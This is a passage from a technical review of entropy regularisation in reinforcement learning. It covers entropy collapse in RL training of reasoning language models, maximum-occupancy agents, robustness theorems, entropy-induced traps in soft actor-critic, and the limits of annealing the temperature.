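Cui and colleagues tried the conventional remedies first. An entropy loss had little effect at coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001, but made entropy explode at 0.01. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the alternatives. A KL penalty against the reference model also stabilised entropy, but lowered accuracy.

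The paper's own methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act on the few tokens where high probability and high advantage coincide. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities relative to the model that generated the current batch. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on seven mathematics tests was 38.6 with plain GRPO, 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 45.8, 50.3 and 52.2. Neither method adds anything to the reward, so neither creates a preference for prefixes with many good continuations. Because KL-Cov's comparison model changes with every batch, its penalty does not keep the model close to its starting point.

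Entropy and accuracy both change steadily during the same training runs, so the curve linking them doesn't prove that gains in accuracy require a loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with an entropy term that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. The term's coefficient grew for as long as entropy stayed below that level. Entropy hovered around its starting level, yet accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, kept rising and passed that of the run without the term. This was a small test on one model, but it shows that the trade-off is avoidable in at least one case. Cui and colleagues also caution that their curve may not be universal.

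In later comparisons, entropy did not reliably indicate accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), GTPO drove entropy nearly to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, when always choosing the most probable token. In one 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov, which limits the loss of entropy, accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses ran into the length limit. *What Broke & Why* describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening.

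### How many continuations remain

Small changes in entropy per token make a large difference over a whole response. A 100-token response averaging 0.3 nats per token has as much entropy as a uniform choice among e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, strings. At 0.03 nats per token, the choice is among only about 20. Cui and colleagues report a similar gap late in training, when entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high as the baseline.

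However, most of those strings may be rewordings of the same solution. A more useful measure is Pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. Jin and colleagues found that higher entropy went with more diverse responses, but the correlation between entropy and Pass@64 ranged from 0.59 on one mathematics test to −0.32 on a test of following instructions. When they made four updates per batch instead of one, entropy fell faster and training rewards rose, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than 1% and Pass@64 declined. The extra training made the model better at producing answers that were already likely.

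Single-answer accuracy can also hide differences in how many problems a model can solve over repeated attempts. Among the 7-billion-parameter models in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit, had the best single-answer accuracy on MATH500, at 77.2%. KL-Cov and another method, EP-GRPO, did better on Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, with 94.0% and 94.8% against DAPO's 92.6%. All three models could still reach a correct answer to most problems, although Pass@64 doesn't measure how many different correct solutions they retained.

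Entropy also doesn't measure whether a trained model favors prefixes that leave many ways to succeed. A model might always choose prefix B and then always write the same completion, so its entropy would be zero. It could still have learned to choose B because half of the original model's continuations from B were correct.

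## What agents do while the entropy bonus is on

The effect of an entropy bonus on behaviour is easiest to see when the bonus is the only reward. Agents trained this way keep themselves alive and moving without being told to. When there is also a task, the bonus can help an agent cope with surprises, but it can also draw the agent into situations where it is free to do anything and nothing it does matters.

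### Entropy as the only reward

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that animals behave as if entropy were their only reward. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an animal eats in order to keep moving, and does not move in order to eat. Their agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action) ) ]

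When β = 0, this is the soft value with every task reward set to zero. A positive β adds a reward for chance outcomes, such as those of the turnstile that opens one of two doors at random.

The agent avoids death because the model treats it as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where its only action is to stay. A single action has no entropy, so this state has a value of exactly 0, while any state that leads to real choices has a higher value. Suppose an agent has eight safe moves and one fatal move at every step, with β = 0 and γ = 0.9. Being alive is then worth about α log 8 / (1 − γ), or 20.8α, and the agent picks the fatal move about once in a billion choices. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) calls such behaviour life-preserving.

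The result depends on the modeller giving a dead agent only one action. If the simulator still accepted all nine moves after death, being dead would have the same value as being alive (the duplicate-action problem again), and the agent would pick the fatal move one time in nine. A KL penalty against a uniform reference policy has the same effect. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent with only this penalty walks at random whether or not there are absorbing states.

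Continuous actions can have negative entropy. If staying alive requires very precise movements, its value can therefore fall below 0, and the agent then scores higher under the formula by dying.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first tested the entropy agent on a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. They compared it with a random walker and with an agent that maximised food but took enough random actions to live as long as the entropy agent. All the agents lost one unit of energy per step and died when they had none left. Over runs of 50,000 steps, the entropy agent entered all four rooms. The food maximiser spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker starved before it had seen much of the grid. When the entropy agent's energy ran low, it headed for food with almost no randomness, giving up choices now to have more later.

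In another grid, a mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The entropy-seeking mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded, and it went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for each step it stayed alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. In a task with a pole hinged to a cart, the run ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. The entropy agent kept the pole swinging from side to side, while an agent rewarded for survival held it nearly upright.

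To test the idea on a larger problem, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran soft actor-critic with zero rewards on a simulated four-legged robot. It learned to stay on its feet, walk, spin and sometimes jump. After they added an energy store and a food source, the robot went straight to the food and then wandered off.

As expected, these agents behave more variably than reward maximisers, since their objective rewards variety. Their trips to the food are better evidence for the theory, because the objective has no term for food or energy. The agent seeks food for the choices it makes possible, which is an instrumental kind of option value.

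### Chance outcomes and information

With a positive β the agent also seeks out places where its actions have unpredictable results. In a version of the four-room grid, every action in one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. The agent went into that room more when β was larger. It went there less when the discount factor was closer to 1, because it could not reliably reach food from there. On the cart, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the controls fail at random in the right half of the track. An agent with β = 0 avoided that half, and agents with a higher β spent more time there, which in some cases considerably reduced their survival.

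They also gave the agent a lever that opened a fence around a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and almost always with β = 1. They call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent's objective has no term for the pet's welfare. The pet's position is part of the agent's observed state, so giving the pet more room makes the next state harder to predict.

An outcome can be unpredictable without teaching the agent anything. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) give a five-state example in which the agent first chooses between an action that reveals an unknown fact about the environment and one that produces observations unrelated to that fact. They consider only policies that depend on the current state alone. With equal weights on action entropy and next-state entropy, every optimal policy of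 this kind takes the informative action only a third of the time.

The formula gives the same odds whenever one action leads to a fixed outcome and the other to a fair coin toss. The toss adds log 2 to the second action's value, and exp(log 2) = 2, so the agent chooses it twice as often. The revealing action gets no such bonus because the objective measures randomness under the environment's true rules. If those rules fix what the agent will see, the entropy is zero, even if the agent doesn't yet know what that is. An agent that keeps many paths open can therefore remain ignorant of which paths are good.

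### What the robustness theorems cover

A robot that chooses between doors at random can still get through a hall after someone jams one of them. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turn this intuition into two theorems about an imagined adversary who changes the problem, within limits, to make the agent's policy do as badly as possible.

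In the first theorem the adversary changes the rewards. In the hall, where each door is worth 1, it must add amounts u₁ and u₂ that satisfy

exp(−u₁/α) + exp(−u₂/α) ≤ 1

At α = 0.5, the adversary could add 0.35 to both doors, or 0.05 to one and 1.18 to the other. A robot that picks a door by coin toss averages at least 1.35, the hall's soft value, whatever the adversary chooses, while one that always takes the same door is guaranteed barely more than 1. The soft value is thus the return that a randomising agent can guarantee over this set of reward functions.

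This set only lets the adversary raise the rewards, so the guarantee doesn't cover a door that loses its reward after training. To protect against lower rewards, the designer must train the agent on a reward function that is lower still. Eysenbach and Levine tested a way to find such a function on ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. Their policies averaged 91% of the best achievable worst-case reward, while choosing uniformly at random achieved 60%.

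The second theorem covers changes in where actions lead. It sets α to 1, requires positive rewards and trains the agent on a pessimistic reward,

(1/T) log r + H(next state | state, action),

where T is the number of steps in a run. The agent's score on this reward gives a lower bound on its return, measured by the original reward r, under any dynamics close enough to those of training. When actions form a finite list, the permitted distance is at least the policy's total action entropy over the run, so a more random policy has a guarantee that reaches further. But an agent trained on r itself has no guarantee for r, a point that Eysenbach and Levine stress.

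The theorem also doesn't cover the jammed door, or the obstacle experiments that Eysenbach and Levine use to illustrate it. Their measure of distance becomes infinite when the new dynamics rule out a movement that was possible during training, as a solid wall does.

### Obstacles, pushes and moved targets

In the main obstacle experiment, a simulated arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and a barrier of three blocks appeared only during testing. The agent with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got around the barrier, while the agent without one had learned a single route and almost always hit it. Both agents used the same program, but the second had its entropy coefficient lowered from 0.01 to 0.00001, so the bonus is a plausible cause of the difference.

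The clearest measurements come from a task in which the arm inserts a peg into a hole. A search procedure looked for the hole position that would hurt each agent's performance most. When it could move the hole only slightly, the agents with and without the bonus both succeeded nearly every time. When it could move the hole 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent with the bonus still solved the task, and at larger distances neither did. In another test, a push displaced the puck after 20 steps. All the agents did well without a push, but only the one with the largest entropy coefficient coped with larger pushes.

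Training with an entropy bonus has a different effect from adding random noise after training. On a flat map with penalized regions, the entropy agent moved almost deterministically past those regions and more randomly afterwards. When a new wall appeared, it often found a way around. A deterministic agent with added noise could also get past the wall, but only by straying into the penalized regions.

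Eysenbach and Levine also report that, on four standard robot tasks, only the agents with an entropy bonus did well against the worst-case rewards. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those agents had trained to maximise the score used in the test. The worst-case reward for an action was r − log π, which makes the worst-case score the same as the entropy-regularised objective.

None of these tests distinguishes between two possible sources of robustness. The agent may succeed because it still acts randomly during the test and so tries several routes, or because its critic led it to places from which several routes remain. A random actor is enough for the first, but the second requires entropy in the critic.

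### A state with many actions and one outcome

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows how the same preference can go wrong. In its toy problem, an action is any number between −1 and 1. At the start, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. From the good state, an action within 0.1 of zero earns a final reward of 1, and every other action earns −20. From the bad state, every action earns −1.

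An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state and then acts precisely. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, and with the final reward arriving one step after the second action, the soft values are

V(good) = log(0.2 e^0.99 + 1.8 e^−19.8) ≈ −0.62

V(bad) = log(2 e^−0.99) ≈ −0.30

The numbers 0.2, 1.8 and 2 are the widths of the ranges of actions. In the good state the agent earns a discounted reward of 0.99, but it must keep its actions within a range of width 0.2, which has an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61. In the bad state it loses 0.99 but can spread its actions over the whole range of width 2, which has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. The bad state therefore has the higher total, because its entropy is 2.30 higher and its reward is only 1.98 lower.

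The paper's appendix discounts slightly differently, applying the factor of 0.99 once, at the start, and leaving the final rewards undiscounted. This gives −0.603 for actions leading to the good state and −0.304 for those leading to the bad one, so the order is the same.

For other temperatures, the good state is worth very nearly 0.99 + α log 0.2 and the bad state −0.99 + α log 2. The two are equal at

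α = 1.98 / log 10 ≈ 0.86

Below this temperature the agent prefers the good state. At α = 0.2, the setting in the paper's robot experiments, the best soft policy would enter the bad state only about once in 2,000 runs. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that at any positive temperature, some reward for the bad state will reverse this preference. At α = 0.2 that reward would have to lie between about 0.53 and 1. A lower temperature therefore limits how much reward the agent will give up, but the agent can still prefer the bad state.

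Even at α = 1, the exact soft policy chooses the good state 42% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse in the experiment because its Gaussian policy centred on the middle of the wrong half. Zhang and colleagues put the two action values for soft actor-critic's learned policies at −1.70 and −0.49, much further apart than in the exact solution, partly because a Gaussian policy must stay well inside the narrow range to keep its tails away from the −20. PPO without an entropy bonus learned to go to the good state.

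In the bad state, the agent can choose among many actions, but they all lead to the same outcome, so the bonus rewards freedom of action that gives the agent no useful alternatives. Replacing the bonus with a KL penalty against a uniform policy would not fix this, because both states have the same range of actions and the change would only subtract the same constant from the bonus in each. Rewarding the entropy of the next state would fix it, because the agent's actions in the bad state don't affect what happens next.

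The agent's preference would be sensible if the robot's motors added enough Gaussian noise to each action. If the standard deviation of the noise is above about 0.06, the robot misses the narrow range more than 9.5% of the time, and the penalties of −20 bring its average reward in the good state below −1. The bad state is then the better choice even without a bonus. A robot that cannot control its movements precisely benefits from a wide range of equally good actions, and the entropy bonus makes a precise robot prefer such a range too.

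### Adding traps to any environment

Zhang and colleagues extend the toy problem to a general theorem. Take any environment with continuous actions and choose a state s in it. Between s and each state that can follow it, insert a new intermediate state. One range of actions there leads on to the original next state, and another leads to a dead end. The soft value of the intermediate state is

V = α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

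where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the two ranges, Q₁ is the value of continuing and Q₂ is the value of the dead end. By adjusting the widths and the dead end's reward, the designer can give V any value at all.

The Boltzmann policy at s depends only on the soft values of what follows, so this control is enough to produce any policy at s. The soft values of the original states don't change, so the agent behaves as before everywhere else. For an agent that maximises reward alone, a small reward for continuing, equal to (1 − γ) times the value of the original next state, cancels the discounting from the extra step and leaves the best policy unchanged.

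Applying the construction at every state makes the best soft policy match the worst policy of the original environment, while the best plain policy keeps its full return. More training or better exploration would not help, because the soft agent has already found the best policy for its objective, which includes the entropy bonus. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that the best soft policy earns a good return. It doesn't show how often such traps occur in practice, since the designer chooses the widths and rewards to mislead the agent.

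### Vehicles and quadrotors

To look for natural traps, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated control tasks, using five runs of each. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor and making a four-legged robot walk. Soft actor-critic did better on the other three.

The quadrotor had to follow a straight path. In a simplified version of the task, where the agent controlled only total thrust and pitch, soft actor-critic learned quickly. When the agent had to set the speeds of all four rotors, soft actor-critic failed and PPO succeeded. Precise control matters more in the second version because a poor combination of speeds can leave the quadrotor unable to recover.

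PPO and soft actor-critic differ in many ways besides the bonus, so the bonus may not explain a difference in their scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second critic on the same experience, but without entropy in its targets. At one point when the vehicle was about to leave the track, this plain critic gave high values only to a small range of actions that combined braking with steering back. The soft critic gave higher values to an action that took the vehicle further off the track, towards states where the policy was highly random. Their values differed in a similar way for a quadrotor that was losing height.

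They then built a variant called SAC-AdaEnt, which uses both critics. For each state, it samples several actions and compares the two critics' ratings of them. If the ratings are similar enough, the actor learns from the soft critic as usual; otherwise, it learns from the plain one. The actor keeps its own entropy term in both cases, so the variant removes the value of future entropy only where that value seems to distort the choice. Zhang and colleagues made the same change to soft Q-learning. The table gives each method's average score and standard deviation; higher scores are better.

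| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with the same switch | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

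Switching critics improved the average score of both algorithms on the vehicle and the quadrotor. Soft actor-critic's improvement on the vehicle was smaller than the spread between runs, so the quadrotor results are stronger evidence. Automatic temperature tuning helped on the vehicle but made the quadrotor worse. The tuning uses one temperature for all states, so it can't remove the bonus only where precision matters.

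These results support the explanation that entropy in the critic caused part of the failure. They don't show that SAC-AdaEnt is a practical remedy, and Zhang and colleagues don't present it as one. Comparing the two critics reliably requires a broad view of the possible actions at each state, which is unrealistic when a robot has many joints.

### When the same pull helps

The three tasks on which soft actor-critic did better were Hopper, Obstacle2D and Acrobot. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forward. Partway through training, the soft critic favoured leaning forward, while the plain critic preferred steadier postures. Leaning was risky and looked worse at the time, but it led the robot to a faster way of moving. The plain critic's ratings were based on a policy that had not yet learned to hop well, so they undervalued a posture that only a better policy could exploit.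 (Hopper's runs end when the robot falls, so the bonus may also have helped by rewarding longer runs.)

The effect is easier to see in Obstacle2D, where an agent must reach a goal behind a wall. It can clear the wall with one long step past either end. It earns rewards for getting closer to the goal, loses 200 for hitting the wall and gains 500 for arriving. PPO settled on moving to the area in front of the wall, which earned some reward immediately. Its policy became less random as training went on, so it became even less likely to try the ends. The entropy bonus kept soft actor-critic's policy spread out, and the agent learned to go around the wall.

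The same pattern appeared on Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing upright and stay there. Both algorithms learned to swing it up, but PPO lost its randomness too early and never learned to hold it steady.

In these tasks the bonus compensated for plain values that were still wrong or a policy that had stopped exploring, and the agent could usually recover from a bad attempt. Recovery was harder with the quadrotor. Even on the tasks where soft actor-critic did well, removing the value of future entropy at selected states did not lower average scores much. SAC-AdaEnt, which does this, scored 501.5 on Obstacle2D, against 502.0 for soft actor-critic, and −36 on Acrobot, against −45. On Hopper its average was 6% lower, but its scores varied about three times as much.

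## What remains when the temperature is lowered to zero with exact values

There are three ways to remove the entropy bonus from a trained agent:

- Its owner can stop it from acting randomly but keep the soft values it has learned.
- Its owner can lower the temperature towards zero and recompute the exact soft values at every temperature along the way.
- Its owner can switch the bonus off and train the network for a limited time without it.

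Under the last of these, the outcome depends on how fast a network unlearns old values. The other two have exact answers, which differ from each other.

### Acting greedily on stored soft values

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest stored value. Users of soft actor-critic often do something similar when they test or deploy a robot, using the mean of the actor's distribution instead of sampling from it. The behaviour is no longer random, but the values behind it still include the entropy bonus.

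The robot at the fork, trained at α = 0.5, now goes right every time instead of about 60% of the time. In the hall it then always takes the same door, so on each run it gives up 0.1 in reward to reach a choice of doors it no longer uses.

The effect is larger when the choices continue. Suppose a junction leads to two branches, and the agent stays forever in the one it enters. Every state in both branches has two actions. In the wide branch, the two are always equally good. In the narrow branch, one is so much worse that the agent almost never takes it. Let γ be 0.9, and let the plain value of entering the wide branch be 0.1 lower than that of entering the narrow one.

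Each choice in the wide branch earns a bonus of α log 2, and the earliest of them is one step away from the junction. Entering the wide branch therefore brings an extra

γα log 2 / (1 − γ) = 9 × 0.693α = 6.24α

At α = 0.5 this is 3.12, so the wide branch's stored value is 3.02 higher than the narrow branch's. A greedy agent always enters the wide branch, and would even if it were worse by 3. More accurate learning would not help, because these are the correct soft values for that temperature.

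### The threshold temperature

Recomputing the values as α falls gives a different result. With n actions in each state and V* for the plain optimal value, the bounds on the log-sum-exp add up over an endless discounted run to

0 ≤ V(s) − V*(s) ≤ α log n / (1 − γ)

Soft values thus converge to plain optimal values as α approaches zero. At the junction, the bonus shrinks while the shortfall of the wide branch stays at 0.1. The two are equal when

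α = 0.1 / 6.24 ≈ 0.016

Below this temperature, the narrow branch has the higher soft value. The table shows how the agent's choice changes and compares it with a case where the two branches have the same plain value.

| α | Bonus for the wide branch | Soft value of wide minus narrow | Probability of wide, if worse by 0.1 | Probability of wide, if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.12 | 3.02 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
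| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 78% | 99.8% |
| 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.0001% | 99.8% |

The middle columns show the branch that is worse by 0.1. Its probability hardly changes as α falls from 0.5 to 0.05, then collapses by the time α reaches 0.005. Someone who lowered the temperature to 0.05 and saw no change in behaviour might wrongly conclude that the preference for this branch was permanent.

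The same argument gives a threshold for any finite problem. An action whose plain value is lower than the best action's by Δ can't have the higher soft value once

α < Δ(1 − γ) / (γ log n)

The junction is the worst case for two actions, since one branch earns the largest possible bonus and the other earns almost none. A longer horizon lowers the threshold for α. At γ = 0.99, α must fall to 0.0015 before the agent stops preferring a wide branch that is worse by 0.1.

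### The preference that survives between equal branches

The last column of the table never changes. When the branches have the same plain value, their soft values differ by only 6.24α, and this difference vanishes as α approaches zero. But the Boltzmann policy divides the difference by α before exponentiating it, so the temperature cancels:

odds of wide to narrow = exp( [γα log 2 / (1 − γ)] / α ) = 2^(γ/(1−γ)) = 2⁹ = 512

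The agent enters the wide branch 512 times as often as the narrow one at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.000001, although at the lower temperature their soft values differ by only about six millionths. At a temperature of exactly zero, every division of probability between the branches is optimal. Annealing therefore selects one of many optimal policies, and the one it selects still strongly favours keeping options open.

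The odds of taking the worse branch are 512 × exp(−0.1/α). As α falls, the 512 stays fixed but the exponential shrinks to zero, so the odds do too.

The strength of the remaining preference depends on how many choices lie ahead and how soon they come. If both turns at the robot's original fork had a plain value of 0.9, the hall's single choice between two doors would make the odds of going right only 2^0.9 to 1, or about 1.87 to 1, so the robot would go right 65% of the time. If such choices continued forever and γ were 0.99, the odds would be 2⁹⁹ to 1, or about 6 × 10²⁹ to 1.

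Exact ties are common in grid mazes, where several shortest routes often lead to one goal. They are rarer when rewards measure continuous quantities such as energy use. But an agent whose temperature stops at a small positive number also treats near-ties as ties. At α = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, it still prefers the wide branch if that branch is worse by less than 0.006.

### Why the limit is the most random optimal policy

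The junction is an instance of a general theorem. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove that when agents have a KL penalty against a reference policy, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the best penalised policy converges to a single optimal policy as the temperature approaches zero. Of all optimal policies, this one has the smallest long-run divergence from the reference, with later states counting for less. If the reference is uniform and every state has the same number of actions, it is the optimal policy with the greatest long-run entropy.

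The main step of the proof is short. In terms of entropy, it runs as follows:

1. Compare the best soft policy at temperature α with any policy that is optimal for the task alone.
2. The soft policy scores at least as high on return plus α times long-run entropy, since it maximises that sum.
3. Its return can't be higher, because the other policy already has the highest possible return. Its entropy must therefore be at least as high.
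4. The return it gives up is at most α times its surplus of entropy, so this loss disappears as α approaches zero.
5. The comparison of entropies holds at every temperature, so it also holds in the limit.

The limiting policy is therefore optimal for the task, and no other optimal policy is more random in the long run. Jhaveri and colleagues show that the long-run divergence is strictly convex, so no other policy has this property.

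At the junction with equal branches, a policy that enters the wide branch with probability p has a long-run entropy of H(p) + 9p log 2, where H(p) is the entropy of the choice at the junction itself. This reaches its maximum of 6.240 nats at p = 512/513, which matches the odds above. Always entering the wide branch gives slightly less, 6.238 nats.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, identify the same limit in a different way, by studying natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities. In its idealised form, the policy changes continuously and the gradients are exact. They prove that after training this way for a time t on task reward alone, the agent has exactly the policy that would be optimal under a KL penalty, at temperature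 1/t, for departing from its initial policy.

An agent that starts out uniformly random and never receives an entropy bonus would thus also end up with odds of 512 to 1. Early in training, it still takes the costly action in the narrow branch fairly often, so the wide branch brings higher returns. By the time it stops making this mistake, it has shifted heavily to the wide branch, and nothing then pushes it back. The size of the cost doesn't affect the final odds, because the agent learns to avoid a more costly action proportionally sooner.

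This result applies to tables of exact probabilities, in problems where every state has some chance of being visited. For updates of finite size, Müller and Cayci cite earlier proofs that the policy converges to the most random optimal policy when training includes an entropy term that gradually shrinks. Without such a term, the work they cite only gives a limit on how fast the probability of an optimal action can fall. Still, the continuous-time result means that when an agent prefers the branch with more open options among equally good ones, this does not prove that it was trained with an entropy bonus.

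### A three-state example

Jhaveri and colleagues illustrated their theory on a problem with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. They used soft Q-learning with a uniform reference policy and lowered the temperature. In one state both actions were optimal, yet the learned policy concentrated on one of them, which they describe as a collapse.

A complete collapse would contradict their own theorem. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability increases from zero, so the most random optimal policy gives some probability to every optimal action in every state it visits. With two actions per state, the future entropy from two possible next states can differ by at most log 2 / (1 − γ). After discounting this difference by γ, the odds between two optimal actions can't exceed 512 to 1 at γ = 0.9. The less favoured action therefore has a probability of at least 1/513, or about 0.2%, which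 is practically invisible on a plot of action probabilities.

Learned policies can still go past this limit, because the policy also divides errors in the learned values by α. At α = 0.001, an error of 0.01 in one action value changes the odds by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The surviving preference at that temperature comes from a difference of only 0.006 between the two branches, so estimation errors in a trained network at low temperature could easily decide which of two equally good branches the agent enters.

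### Separate temperatures for valuing and acting

Jhaveri and colleagues propose the temperature decoupling gambit, a way to anneal without this preference. The agent acts at temperature α but uses soft values computed at a lower temperature σ. As α falls, σ must fall faster, so that σ/α approaches zero, as it does with σ = α².

At the junction with equal branches, the stored values now differ by 6.24σ, and the policy divides this difference by α. The odds become

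512^(σ/α)

With σ = α², the exponent is α. The odds of entering the wide branch are 22.6 to 1 at α = 0.5, 1.87 to 1 at α = 0.1 and 1.06 to 1 at α = 0.01. As α goes to 0, the agent's chance of entering each branch approaches one half.

In general, the decoupled policy converges to the reference policy with all suboptimal actions removed. If the reference is uniform, the limiting policy chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in each state. The proof bounds the distance between the decoupled policy and a policy based on the limiting values by a multiple of σ/α, which is why that ratio must go to zero. A choice such as σ = α³ brings the two policies closer at the same acting temperature.

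Decoupling the two temperatures also weakens the preference for a worse branch sooner. When the wide branch is worse by 0.1, an agent that uses α = 0.02 both to compute its values and to act enters that branch 78% of the time. The rate falls to 0.8% if the agent computes its values at σ = 0.0004 and still acts at 0.02.

Neither limiting policy is more diverse in every sense. The decoupled one is more random at the junction, but half of its runs end in the narrow branch, where it has no equally good actions left to choose between. Its long-run entropy is 3.81 nats, against 6.24 for the ordinary limit. Decoupling also doesn't solve the problem of duplicate actions, because a door with three separately listed handles still gets three equal shares of probability.

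Two optimal policies have the same average return but may differ in risk. In another of the paper's examples, two actions are both optimal, but one gives a guaranteed return of 2 and the other gives a return of 4 or 0 with equal probability. How often the annealed agent takes the gamble depends on which optimal policy the annealing selects.

Jhaveri and colleagues estimated the distribution of returns in this example at temperatures from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁹, using 64-bit and then 32-bit arithmetic. With a single temperature, the 64-bit and 32-bit estimates converged to different distributions, but with decoupling both came close to the intended one.

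Rounding is enough to explain the discrepancy. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 2 are about 2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, which is some 200 times the lowest temperature, 10⁻⁹, so a single rounding error can make the agent practically certain of one action. In this test the decoupled agent chose actions at a temperature equal to the square root of the one used for its values. When the value temperature was 10⁻⁹, it acted at about 3 × 10⁻⁵, where the same rounding error barely changes its action probabilities.

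### How fast the lost reward disappears

An older and more general result limits the return that a soft policy gives up to a multiple of α. At the junction this limit is 6.93α. Müller and Cayci prove that the actual loss eventually falls much faster, in proportion to

exp(−Δ/α)

apart from a factor that is polynomial in 1/α. Here Δ is the smallest shortfall in plain value of any suboptimal action in any state. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponential, so no better rate is possible in general. The soft policy approaches the most random optimal policy at the same exponential rate.

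When the wide branch is worse by 0.1, Δ is 0.1 and the agent loses 0.1 each time it enters that branch. At α = 0.01, the older bound allows an average loss of 0.069, but the actual average loss is 0.0023. At α = 0.005, the bound is 0.035 and the actual average loss is about 10⁻⁷.

The polynomial factor weakens the guarantee despite the exponential rate. In this example the factor is (1/α)^6.9, and the exponential doesn't outweigh it until α falls below about 0.0024. The theorem therefore describes the last stage of annealing, well after the preference for the worse branch has disappeared.

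Training also adds an error, which shrinks more slowly at lower temperatures. After k updates with step size η at temperature α, entropy-regularised natural policy gradient has an optimisation error of about exp(−αηk). Setting this equal to the regularisation error, exp(−Δ/α), gives a temperature proportional to 1/√k and a total error that falls exponentially in √k. Müller and Cayci compare this with earlier guarantees, under which the error fell only in proportion to (log k)/k.

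### Lowering the temperature during training

In practice, a designer who anneals the temperature seldom solves the problem completely at one temperature before moving to the next. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, analyse soft value iteration, which updates the values of all states in repeated sweeps, when the temperature changes between sweeps. They prove that the values converge to the plain optimal values as long as the temperature approaches zero, even as slowly as 1/log N after N sweeps.

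Smirnova and Dohmatob's error bound adds up all past temperatures, each multiplied by γ for every sweep since. The error therefore shrinks at the slower of two rates, that of the temperature and that set by γ. With γ = 0.9, if the temperature falls by 5% per sweep, the error shrinks in proportion to it. If the temperature falls by 20% per sweep, the error falls by about 10% per sweep, as it would without a bonus. In a small cliff-walking task, the errors followed these rates closely. Smirnova and Dohmatob caution that the theorem doesn't supply a schedule for a given problem. Cooling too fast leaves too little exploration, and cooling too slowly delays convergence.

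Convergence of the values doesn't settle how the agent chooses between equal branches. The stored values contain leftovers from earlier, higher temperatures, while the policy divides them by the current, lower one. Suppose the temperature falls by a factor ρ at each sweep, with ρ between γ and 1. For the junction with equal branches, the soft value iteration formula gives odds that approach

2^(γ/(ρ−γ))

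The odds are close to the familiar 512 to 1 when ρ is close to 1, and rise to 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) to 1 at ρ = 0.95. If the temperature falls by more than 10% per sweep, they grow without limit. Under a schedule such as 1/N, the odds return to 512 to 1 because the percentage decrease in temperature from one sweep to the next becomes negligible.

Fast annealing therefore strengthens the preference between equal branches. The probability of choosing a branch that is worse by a fixed amount still goes to zero under any of these schedules, because the values converge.

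### What is unproved for continuous problems

Much less is known when states and actions are continuous. The proof for finite problems requires an optimal policy with finite divergence from the reference. If a robot's task has a single best torque in each state, the optimal policy always outputs that exact torque, so its divergence from a uniform reference is infinite and the proof does not apply.

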